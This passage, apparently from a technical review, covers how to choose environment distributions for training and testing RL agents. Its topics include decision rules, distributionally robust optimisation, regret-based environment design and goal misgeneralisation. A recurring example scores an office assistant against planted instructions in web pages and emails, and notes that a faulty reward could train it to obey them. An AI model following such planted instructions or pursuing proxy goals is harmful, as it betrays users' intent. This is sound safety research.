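Since this is below one, at least one set of 71 environments must contain all 3,915, and software can often find a smaller set. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies the idea to driving images and derives datasets of practical size that cover every pair of conditions in the chosen domain.

Pairwise sampling is especially useful against goal misgeneralisation because it breaks up correlations. If a level generator has separate settings for the positions of the coin and the end wall, a pairwise design must include levels where the two are apart. One such level in 71 may be too few to change what the agent learns, but developers could see the problem if that level were in a test ensemble.

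The method can miss failures that need three conditions at once, like those of the Inland Empire water plan. Thirty parameters with three values each have 109,620 three-way combinations. The same calculation shows that 308 environments are enough to cover them all, which is still practical for testing in a fast simulator.

*Diversity-seeking sampling* searches for environments that differ from those already in the ensemble, as the genetic algorithm in the tax and subsidy study did. *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* reports that, in a later water-planning method, strategies found with a varied and policy-relevant set of scenarios were more robust than those found with one reference scenario.

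Measuring the diversity of a set of scenarios requires choosing how to measure the distance between them. Cohen and colleagues averaged two numbers, the smallest distance between any two scenarios and the mean distance over all pairs. They warn that a few outliers raised the score of their high-regret set. A search can avoid relying on one overall score by dividing the possible scenarios into cells and looking for scenarios in each. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, divides a simulated football pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and looks for situations in each cell that expose weaknesses in a trained team. This guarantees variety in the ball's position, but not in how the opponents play.

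### How many environments agents needed

Reinforcement learning researchers have two well-established ways to turn a parameter list into training data. One is *procedural generation*, in which a program builds each environment from rules and random numbers. In Samvelyan's example from MiniHack, a toolkit based on the game NetHack, a few lines of code draw two rivers of lava, water or ice, add two random monsters and turn 5% of the floor into trees.

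In *domain randomisation*, developers draw environment settings at random during training. Roboticists use it to help policies move from simulation to the real world. They vary settings such as lighting and friction, hoping the range is wide enough that reality resembles something the robot has already encountered. Purely random drawing can be wasteful because, as Jiang points out, the most informative environments may come up rarely or never. Some methods therefore look for environments where the agent has high regret.

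In early experiments, agents needed surprisingly many training levels to generalize. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, CoinRun agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and the gap between training and test scores was still noticeable at 16,000. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 16 Procgen games with 100 to 100,000 levels, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that about 1,000 were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid worlds.

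Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent moved on only after completing the current level. The agents got good at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

These figures are historical results and not guidance, because they come from small networks and depend on how much the levels of a game differ. They also measure only whether an agent's score holds up on new levels from the same generator, which is a narrower property than safety. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin had generalised well by that measure.

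Recent papers on language models count environments differently, often using the word for a whole problem generator or simulated world that contains many environments in the sense of θ. *RLVE* (2025) trained models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 problem generators, with each larger collection containing the smaller ones. Every increase improved results on generators that the models had not trained on. Although one generator can produce unlimited problems, more data from a single generator was not a substitute for adding generators.

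Research on language-model agents, which take actions over many steps, has used far fewer training environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in four simulated worlds, including a shopping site and a household. In preliminary experiments, performance rose in the training worlds but fell in unfamiliar ones. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used five worlds, including the same shopping site and household.

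A fall with four worlds and a rise with up to 256 generators would fit the view that breadth matters, but the studies differ in many other ways, including the kind of task. Four or five worlds are also too few to show which features of a world help an agent elsewhere, and two of the studies share worlds, so they are not fully independent evidence. All these results, like those on level counts, are about competence.

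### Environments written by other models

People can build only so many worlds by hand, so researchers have begun to use AI models to produce them. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write Python code for new levels of Craftax, a survival game with many stages. The code could change the map and also the rules, such as how much damage an attack does. The language model received data on which skills the agent had mastered and wrote levels suited to those skills. Agents trained this way achieved a 17% higher average return than agents trained with the best earlier method, and sometimes won late-game fights that agents from earlier methods never won.

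Agents spent a fixed 20% of training in the real game so that their training would not drift too far from it. The researchers had to add a bonus for completing each generated level's goal. Without it, agents collected the game's easy rewards and ignored the goal, and the language model could not distinguish a level that was too hard from one the agent was neglecting. The only check on a new level was whether its code ran without errors. That is enough for a training aid, but a safety test would also need someone to check that the level poses the intended problem.

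Mitsides and colleagues ran all this code in a fixed game engine, so every level had the same mechanics. Driving researchers often use *world models* instead, which are neural networks that generate the scene. These can produce a scene on request, such as a child crossing the road in fog. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that the self-driving company Nuro generated from a text description to fill a gap in its coverage.

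*Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) notes that tuning world models for a particular domain often makes their scenes look better but can make interactions between vehicles and pedestrians less accurate. This tradeoff is bad for safety training, because the scenes are usually meant to show how a pedestrian reacts to the car.

### Blind spots, and who decides what is plausible

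All these methods work within a list of parameters that people wrote or a model produced. One agent in the original CoinRun study trained on about two million different levels, all with the coin at the far right. The same researchers built a variant called CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random, so they had the technical means to move the coin. Its position probably seemed unimportant for what they wanted to measure.

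*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) describes a paradox: developers need to know which correlation is misleading to choose environments that expose it, but they need the right environments to find out which one is misleading. The paper's example is a well-known set of bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear against water, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. The paper proposes an algorithm that learns which environments to emphasise, and this improved worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks. However, the algorithm reduces the problem without removing it, because it selects from transformations that people supply, such as rotations or changes of colour.

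Tools for finding gaps have the same limit. *What to Test Next* (Aich, Garg and colleagues, 2026) ranks untested combinations of driving conditions, giving priority to rare, under-tested ones and to those that resemble combinations where the system has failed. This can reveal that nobody has tested fog at night near a school, but not that the list of conditions should have included road markings. *SCOUT* reports that even checking which listed conditions a dataset contains is costly at scale, whether people or large AI models do the labelling.

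A list of starting conditions can also miss situations that develop later. In *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems*, Hadjimichael (2026) argues that traditional scenarios often miss problems that emerge when climate, institutions, infrastructure and people interact. The shield-collecting agent faced such a situation after it destroyed all the monsters. Longer test runs may catch some of these cases.

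In RDM, the parties to a decision fill in the XLRM table together, but in AI the developer often does it alone. *Closing the Gaps*, an article by Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, reports that driving projects differ over whether to include pedestrian behaviour in the list at all, and that many organisations adapt the standards to suit their business model. A list that one company considers complete could therefore have gaps that are obvious to another.

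The choice of scenarios affects what people build. For a large dam in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found important differences between designs optimised for different groups of climate scenarios. These differences matter most when the people involved trust different scenarios.

A test ensemble can include any condition that a serious party considers plausible. Nobody has to agree on how probable the condition is, and adding it only requires more test runs. Choosing training conditions is harder, because each condition that developers add reduces the influence of the others, so they have to decide how much weight it deserves. When Cohen and colleagues added dry scenarios with low regret to the training set, the resulting policies did worse in wet scenarios.

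## Criteria for choosing a training distribution

Developers can compare candidate training distributions by training a policy on each, testing all the policies in the same deployment conditions, and applying a rule that ranks the distributions based on the results. Economists and statisticians proposed most of the standard rules around 1950. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), written for RAND, examines which axioms such rules satisfy. Different rules can produce different rankings even from a very small table of results.

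### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The developers of an office assistant have three candidate training distributions. A consists mostly of ordinary requests, C includes many web pages with planted instructions, and B is in between. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each resulting policy completes safely in four deployment conditions, with its regret in brackets.

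| | 1: ordinary requests | 2: long tasks | 3: conflicting instructions | 4: planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 (0) | 97 (0) | 84 (0) | 40 (22) |
| B | 90 (9) | 88 (9) | 82 (2) | 55 (7) |
| C | 80 (19) | 80 (17) | 78 (6) | 62 (0) |

In symbols, *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable score, is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. The table uses the simpler version from the tax and subsidy study, in which the maximum is over the candidates on the menu. The best score in condition 4 is C's 62, so A's regret there is 62 − 40 = 22.

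*Laplace's rule* gives all n conditions equal weight and picks the policy with the highest mean, (1/n) Σ V(π; θ). A's mean is (99 + 97 + 84 + 40)/4 = 80, compared with 78.75 for B and 75 for C, so the rule picks A.

*Wald's rule* picks the policy with the highest worst-case score, min V(π; θ) over the conditions. The worst scores are 40, 55 and 62, so it picks C.

*Hurwicz's rule* looks at both extremes. It picks the policy with the highest value of

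α · max V(π; θ) + (1 − α) · min V(π; θ),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses optimism. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the rule to notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. Here the three values are 40 + 59α, 55 + 35α and 62 + 18α. C wins if α is below about 0.41, A wins if it is above 0.625, and B wins in between.

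*Savage's rule*, also called minimax regret, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 22, 9 and 19, so the rule picks B. B isn't the best policy in any condition, but it is within 9 of the best in every condition.

*Starr's rule* picks the policy that does best in the most conditions. A is best in three conditions, C in one and B in none, so the rule picks A.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) attributes such disagreements partly to which results each rule uses. Wald's rule uses only one score per policy, while Laplace's uses all of them. If one candidate beat another in every condition, the choice of rule would hardly matter. It matters here because the order of A and C reverses in condition 4.

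### Counting acceptable results

Developers may care more about whether a policy is good enough than whether it is the best. A *satisficing* rule sets a threshold t and picks the policy for which V(π; θ) ≥ t in the largest share of environments. McPhail and colleagues use Starr's name for this version too, and recommend it for firm requirements, such as that a city's water supply meet demand.

| Requirement | Conditions A meets | Conditions B meets | Conditions C meets | Choice |
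|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 50 | 3 | 4 | 4 | B or C |
| Score of at least 60 | 3 | 3 | 4 | C |
| Score of at least 70 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Any |
| Score of at least 83 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Regret of at most 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | B |

RDM analysts often use the version in the last row, which scores options by how close they come to the best one, and not only in the worst case.

A count also doesn't show how badly a policy fails. At a threshold of 70, the three policies tie, although A completes only 40% of tasks safely in condition 4 and C completes 62%.

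### Guarding against a set of distributions

Wald's rule gives a barely plausible condition as much influence as an everyday one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that this can make worst-case methods too conservative for practical use. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) guards against a set of distributions instead of a set of single environments. It looks for the policy that achieves

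max over π of min over Λ in P of V(π; Λ),

where P, the *ambiguity set*, contains every distribution of environments that the developers want to guard against. If P contains just one distribution, this is the ordinary average. If P contains every possible distribution, it is Wald's rule.

Suppose the office assistant's developers believe that planted instructions will appear in at most 40% of tasks, and that the other three conditions are equally common. If p is the share of tasks with planted instructions, the average scores are 93.3 − 53.3p for A, 86.7 − 31.7p for B and 79.3 − 17.3p for C. Within that limit, all three are lowest at p = 0.4, where they are 72.0, 74.0 and 72.4, so DRO picks B. With a limit of 30% it would narrowly pick A, and with 60% it would pick C. The developers therefore need to justify their upper limit, but they don't need to settle on a single value of p.

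There are several ways to define the ambiguity set. Kuhn and colleagues describe sets that contain every distribution with a given mean and variance, and sets that contain every distribution within some distance of a reference, such as past usage records. With the second kind, developers can be more cautious by increasing the distance. At a distance of zero, the set contains only the reference. Bounds on deployment risk under a limited shift use the same kind of distance.

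An ambiguity set over frequencies addresses only one kind of doubt. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, separate doubt about how much weight each model deserves from doubt about whether each model is right. For the office assistant, the first kind concerns how often planted instructions occur, and the second concerns whether the planted instructions in the tests resemble those that real attackers write. If they don't, the 40, 55 and 62 in the table are wrong, and reweighting the columns won't correct them.

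### Group DRO

In *group DRO*, the simplest case, developers sort the training data into groups and guard against any mixture of them. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. The method is therefore Wald's rule applied to group averages.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested distributionally robust training on bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but 60.0% for the combination of bird type and background on which it did worst.

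Group DRO alone raised worst-group accuracy on the birds to 76.9%, but it made no difference on a set of celebrity photographs, where accuracy was 41.1% either way. The networks were large enough to classify almost every training image correctly, which left the method no training group to improve. With a strong penalty that stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, group DRO reached 84.6% on the birds and 86.7% on the photographs, while ordinary training reached only 21.3% and 37.8%. A cautious criterion can thus fail to produce a cautious result if training applies it to examples the network has memorised.

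Researchers have since applied the method to language models. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often the model solved them, regrouped them as it improved, and gave more weight to groups where it was doing badly. Across three small models, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 10.6% relative to uniform sampling. Nobody had to label the groups in advance. But difficulty measures competence, and a safety version would need groups that differ in unsafe behaviour.

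### The least favourable mixture

Wald's rule has the same effect as adopting a particular set of probabilities, although it appears not to use any. In the worked example, it leads to the same choice as assuming that every task contains planted instructions.

When developers train a policy for the worst case, the implied mixture often includes several conditions. Suppose a policy has an adjustable level of caution, x, between 0 and 1. It scores 100 − 40x² on ordinary tasks and 100 − 90(1 − x)² on risky ones, so more caution lowers the first score and raises the second. The lower of the two scores is highest when they are equal, at x = 0.6, where both are 85.6.

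Now suppose a second developer simply maximises the average score on a mixture of 60% ordinary and 40% risky tasks. The best level of caution is again 0.6, and the average is 85.6. For any other mixture, some level of caution would give a higher average. The 60/40 split is therefore the *least favourable mixture*, the one on which even the best policy scores lowest. In symbols,

max over π of min over Λ of V(π; Λ) = min over Λ of max over π of V(π; Λ).

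Sagawa and colleagues prove that the solution with the lowest worst-case loss is always optimal for some fixed mixture of the training groups if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a few other conditions hold. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the paper gives a non-convex counterexample with two data points. The lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but training on any fixed weighting of the points leads to 1.0. So there may be no fixed training distribution that gives a neural network the lowest worst-case loss. Group DRO instead changes the weights during training, raising them for groups where the loss is high.

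Guessing the weights can also lower worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, which worked almost as well as group DRO on the two image tasks. On a language task, however, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

Someone who rejects Laplace's rule because it invents probabilities can't prefer Wald's on that ground, because Wald's rule implicitly does the same. Developers could look at the weights that worst-case training assigned to the environments and ask whether anyone believes deployment could have that mix.

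### How each criterion can mislead

An environment in which every policy fails can make Wald's rule useless for choosing between policies. If the office assistant's developers added a fifth condition in which every policy scores 0, all three policies would tie, whatever they scored in the other four. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar problem when training agents to control a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of ordinary levels. When an algorithm chose training levels by how low the agent scored, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of those it collected for most training distributions. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they almost never earned a reward to learn from.

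Removing impossible environments solves only part of the problem. If the best achievable score in the hardest remaining condition is 30%, a policy that scores 30% in every condition still satisfies Wald's rule, even if higher scores are possible in the others.

Savage's rule handles both cases, since every policy has zero regret in a hopeless environment and a policy that scores 30% in an easy one has high regret. But the rule depends on knowing the best achievable result. Suppose the developers try a fourth training distribution, D, which scores 75 in condition 4 and 50 in the others. B's regret in condition 4 rises from 7 to 20, while C's largest regret is still 19. Adding D therefore switches the rule's choice from B to C, even though the rule would not choose D itself, whose largest regret is 49.

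Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, lists this dependence on the menu as one of the ways the rule violates plausible axioms. A defender could reply that the developers learned from D that a score of 75 is possible. If regret is measured against all achievable policies, adding D changes only what the developers know. But they rarely know the true maximum, and estimates can mislead. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, an algorithm that trains for minimax regret did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the maximum from the agent's own past scores.

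For some safety measures, the best achievable result is obvious. An assistant can always leave a file alone, so the lowest achievable rate of unauthorised deletions is zero in every environment. Regret then equals the failure rate, and Savage's rule and Wald's rule lead to the same choice.

The results of rules that count or average depend on how developers divide up the conditions, even when nothing about the assistant or the world changes. Suppose developers split condition 4 into planted instructions in web pages and in emails, with the same scores in both. The means for A, B and C become 72.0, 74.0 and 72.4, so Laplace's rule switches from A to B. If they split it into four such versions, both Laplace's rule and Starr's select C.

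Water planners have the same problem when they sample futures evenly and count those in which a plan succeeds, as *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* showed for the Colorado River. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), a commentary on that research, concludes that such analyses "may not be so neutral after all".

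Splitting a condition doesn't change the ranking under Wald's or Savage's rule, but Gustafsson proves that no rule with this property can also satisfy four other plausible requirements. One of these is that a policy must rank above another if it is at least as good in every condition and better in at least one. Wald's rule violates this requirement, since a policy that scored 100 in conditions 1 to 3 and 62 in condition 4 would only tie with C. Breaking ties by the second-worst score, then the third-worst and so on, fixes this but makes the ranking depend on splits again.

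Averages can also hide rare catastrophes. A condition that makes up 1% of an ensemble can lower the mean score by at most one percentage point, even if the policy fails there every time. One remedy is to weight failures by severity, so that a leaked database counts for more than thousands of unfinished tasks, but people may disagree about how much more. Another is to require a minimum score in every condition before comparing averages. With a minimum of 50%, A is excluded, and B has a higher mean than C.

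Neither remedy helps with a failure that the ensemble doesn't contain, and Wald's rule would miss it too.

### The criterion as part of the framing

RDM analysts often choose a criterion as part of the framing step, and they don't claim that any one criterion is best in all circumstances. In the tax and subsidy study, the combined strategy did well both by minimax regret and by the number of futures in which its regret was low, so the case for it didn't depend on a single criterion. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five measures of robustness on a European energy policy and recommends using several, especially ones that report the average and the spread separately.

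When the criteria disagree, the table shows the trade-off to discuss. Choosing C over A means giving up 19 points on ordinary requests to gain 22 on planted instructions. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on the consequences of a failure, and McPhail and colleagues suggest more cautious criteria where failures are more severe. A might be a reasonable choice for an assistant that can only draft text, but probably not for one that can send money.

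The freedom to choose a criterion is riskier when a developer chooses alone. Someone who wants to release A can decide after seeing the results that averages matter most. Developers could guard against this by writing down the criterion and any threshold before testing, and by publishing the score for every condition so that others can apply a different criterion.

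## Training on the environments where regret is highest

Developers can also use minimax regret to guide a policy's training as it happens. In the office-assistant example, the developers fixed three training distributions, trained a policy on each, and only then calculated regret. In *unsupervised environment design*, an algorithm shifts the training distribution as the policy learns, towards environments where the policy's regret is currently high.

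*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a game. Developers supply a simulator with adjustable parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze. A *teacher* picks environments from the resulting space Θ, and the policy in training, called the *student*, learns in them.

The teacher's reward depends on the method. If the reward is the same for every environment, the teacher can do no better than picking at random, which is domain randomisation. If the reward rises as the student's score falls, the game follows Wald's rule, and the teacher can win by walling off the goal. If the reward is the student's regret, the game follows Savage's rule, and walling off the goal earns the teacher nothing because no policy could have done better.

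Developers rarely know the best achievable score, so the algorithms below have to estimate regret. They differ in how they estimate it and in how they find environments where it is high.

### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, trains three neural networks: the teacher, the student (the protagonist) and a second student (the antagonist). The antagonist's score is used in place of the best achievable score. Each round has four steps.

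1. The teacher builds an environment. In a maze, it places the student, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. Both students play several episodes there.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The teacher and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three networks learn from the result.

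PAIRED stores no environments, so the teacher generates new ones each round. If faster solutions score higher, the teacher gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist has learned the easy mazes, only harder ones earn the teacher a reward, so the difficulty rises without anyone scheduling it.

The researchers tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed to be difficult. The protagonists reached the goal in 40% of trials in a maze called Labyrinth and 18% in one called Maze. Agents trained against a score-minimising teacher reached it in 10% of trials in Labyrinth and none in Maze, and agents trained with domain randomisation never reached it in either. Each figure comes from only five trained agents with ten trials each.

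The difference between two students' scores can be a poor measure of regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that PAIRED often produced simple car-racing tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) brought PAIRED's results close to those of later methods, partly by encouraging more varied behaviour in the teacher and both students.

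### Robust prioritised level replay and ACCEL

Jiang and colleagues' method, *robust prioritised level replay*, searches for environments at random, without a teacher network, and keeps a fixed-size buffer of those with the highest estimated regret. At each step, a weighted coin toss determines whether the algorithm draws a new environment or takes one from the buffer. If the environment is new, the algorithm runs the student there without letting it learn, and stores the environment if the estimated regret is high enough. If it comes from the buffer, the algorithm trains the student on it and updates the estimate.

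An old estimate describes an earlier version of the student, so the algorithm also gives some priority to environments it has not replayed recently. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) writes the probability of replaying a stored environment as

(1 − ρ) · P_S + ρ · P_C,

where P_S is larger for environments with higher estimated regret, P_C is larger for those with older estimates, and ρ sets the balance.

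Jiang and colleagues estimate regret in two ways, both of which use the student's own predictions of its future score. *Maximum Monte Carlo* takes the highest score the student has ever achieved in the environment, R_max, and subtracts the predictions V̂(s_t) at each step t of an episode:

(1/T) Σ (R_max − V̂(s_t)).

*Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which events turned out better than the student predicted, and counts disappointments as zero.

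*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also edits the environments it stores. After training on a stored environment, the algorithm makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high. This relies on similar environments having similar regret. In one experiment, ACCEL started with empty rooms and built increasingly complicated mazes. On a trimmed average, its agents solved nearly all the unfamiliar test mazes, compared with under 80% for robust replay.

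| | PAIRED | Robust replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of environments | Teacher network | Random draws | Random draws and edits |
| Estimate of regret | Gap between two students | Student's own scores and predictions | Student's own scores and predictions |
| What it stores | Nothing | High-regret environments | High-regret environments, including edited ones |
| What the student trains on | Everything the teacher builds | Stored environments only | Stored environments only |

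### The guarantee at equilibrium

A game is at a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist has the lowest possible maximum regret at a Nash equilibrium if the teacher and the antagonist also can't do better by changing their behaviour together. Without that condition, the protagonist is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which means little if the antagonist is weak.

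Robust replay and ACCEL have the same guarantee at equilibrium because their students learn only from stored environments. An earlier version of replay also trained on the random draws. Jiang and colleagues show that its maximum regret could exceed the lowest achievable maximum by up to twice the range of possible scores, multiplied by the share of training spent on random draws. If scores run from 0 to 1, a 10% share allows an excess of 0.2. A 50% share allows an excess of 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't be higher than 1. Leaving the random draws out of training can therefore make the final policy more robust, even though the student trains on less data.

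Low maximum regret is most useful when success and failure have clearly different scores. Suppose successes score between 0.8 and 1, failures score between 0 and 0.1, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is never above 0.2. A policy that fails in any solvable environment has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so minimax regret rules it out. Dennis and colleagues prove this for any scores where the gap between success and failure is wider than the range of scores within each.

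None of these proofs shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Systems of several learning agents may never reach one, so experiments are needed to test whether the guarantee approximately holds in practice.

### Environments that separate two goals

PAIRED, robust replay and ACCEL were attempts to make agents more capable in new environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether the same approach prevents goal misgeneralisation. Their analysis starts with a true goal and a *proxy* goal, such as "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" for a mouse in a maze.

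An environment is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is one example, and training there never penalises a policy that pursues the proxy optimally. An environment is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than C below the maximum on the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are C-distinguishing for some C.

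Let q be the share of C-distinguishing environments in training and r their share in deployment. Assume that all other environments are non-distinguishing and that scores lie between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it finds a policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible.

By the first theorem, if q ≤ ε, training could find a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than rC short on the true goal. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing environments and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most q. If q is 1% and ε is 2%, ordinary training could accept it. If every deployment environment is then distinguishing with C = 0.5, the policy loses more than half a point on average. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how likely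 it is, because it doesn't model which policies training tends to find.

By the second theorem, a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible has an average score within ε of the best in any deployment distribution over Θ, however common distinguishing environments are. The theorem assumes that the student can observe the whole environment, so one policy can be optimal everywhere and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in each environment, and so is its average regret over any distribution. A policy that ignored the cheese would have high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the teacher would keep choosing those mazes.

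In the first theorem, ε limits how far a policy falls short of the best on average. In the second, it limits the policy's maximum regret, which is much harder to achieve. A policy within 2% of the best on average can still fail completely in 2% of environments, while one with a maximum regret of 2% can't fail completely in any. The second theorem also assumes that the teacher finds the highest regret. If the teacher's choice falls short of the highest regret by δ, the bound loosens from ε to ε + δ.

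### The three maze tasks

To see how close real algorithms come, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three tasks set in 13-by-13 mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ and included shares of 0 and 1 for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Task | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share that random sampling needed |
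|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third task, only opening chests earns a reward, and opening each one uses up a key. An agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake will waste time collecting them when they are plentiful.

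When the share of distinguishing levels was below the figure in the last column, agents trained by random sampling stayed competent but pursued the proxy. Regret-based training usually did better. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The methods succeeded by raising the share of distinguishing levels among those the student trained on.

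The researchers also gave the algorithms two regret estimates. One used the student's highest past score in a level, as Maximum Monte Carlo does. The other used a program that computed the exact best achievable score, which would be impossible in most real tasks. With exact scores, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. At a share of 10⁻⁵, the training settings imply that about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million levels ACCEL drew at random in a run of the corner task were distinguishing levels. It could then make many edited copies of those it kept.

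ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the keys-and-chests task when it used estimated scores. Distinguishing levels in this task have few chests, so the student rarely got a high score on them by chance. Its best past score was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret too low as well. Copying levels appears to have made ACCEL's results worse, because it multiplied the levels to which the faulty estimate assigned high regret.

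When the share was exactly zero, robust replay had no distinguishing levels to find. The main version of ACCEL could not create any either, because its edits could move walls but not the cheese. A variant that could also move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure even at zero.

The regret-based runs took nearly twice as long as random sampling, because the algorithms also played levels without learning from them. Random sampling might therefore have caught up if given more training. In the dish task, longer training with random sampling did gradually eliminate misgeneralisation at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

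The thresholds in the table depend partly on how the agent's input is encoded. In the dish task, the input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the input gave the dish's position only once, random sampling was somewhat robust even at small shares. Some agents trained with regret-based methods still failed at certain cheese positions when the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze.

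### What developers still have to supply

The guarantee covers only environments in Θ, so it still depends on what developers thought to vary. The edits that worked at a share of zero show this. The algorithm had no information that the cheese's position mattered, but someone had written an edit that could change it.

The reward must also be right in the rare environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. An error there could do more harm under regret-based training than under random sampling. Suppose a scoring program mistakenly gives an office assistant full marks for following instructions planted in a certain kind of email. An assistant that ignores those instructions would have high measured regret, so the teacher would keep choosing tasks with such emails until the assistant learned to obey. With random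 sampling, the same error might affect too few tasks to change the assistant's behavior.

Developers could reduce this risk by reading a sample of the environments in the buffer. These are where the student's regret is highest under the current scoring rule, so they are also a good place to look for mistakes in that rule.

### When training stalls

The second theorem assumed that one policy can be optimal everywhere, which isn't possible when the student can't see something that matters. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The student scores 1 for turning the correct way and −1 for turning the wrong way, so the best it can do is guess, for an average of 0. The right policy for each maze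 would score 1, so the student's regret is 1 in each, and more training can't reduce it.

If the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal scores 0.9 and failing scores 0, regret in those mazes is at most 0.9, even for a student that has learned nothing. A teacher that maximises regret will keep choosing the two T-mazes, each half of the time, and the student may never learn to solve ordinary mazes, even though it satisfies minimax regret. A similar problem would arise in training an office assistant if two users typed the same request but wanted different things.

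Beukman and colleagues' solution is to play the game in rounds. After the first round, the student's behaviour stays fixed in any situation that can arise in the T-mazes, and the teacher must choose from the remaining environments. Each new round leaves regret in the earlier environments unchanged and can only maintain or lower the maximum regret in the rest. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, did significantly better than standard regret-based training in settings where much of the regret was irreducible. They present it as a proof of concept because it is infeasible to continue until the teacher has chosen every environment.

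Hidden information also weakens the guarantee against goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the shortfall that the guarantee permits grows by the difference between the lowest achievable maximum regret and the unavoidable regret in deployment. If deployment contained only ordinary mazes, this difference would be 1 − 0 = 1. The student can lose at most 0.9 in those mazes, so the guarantee would not rule out any behaviour.

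### Learnability and better estimates of regret

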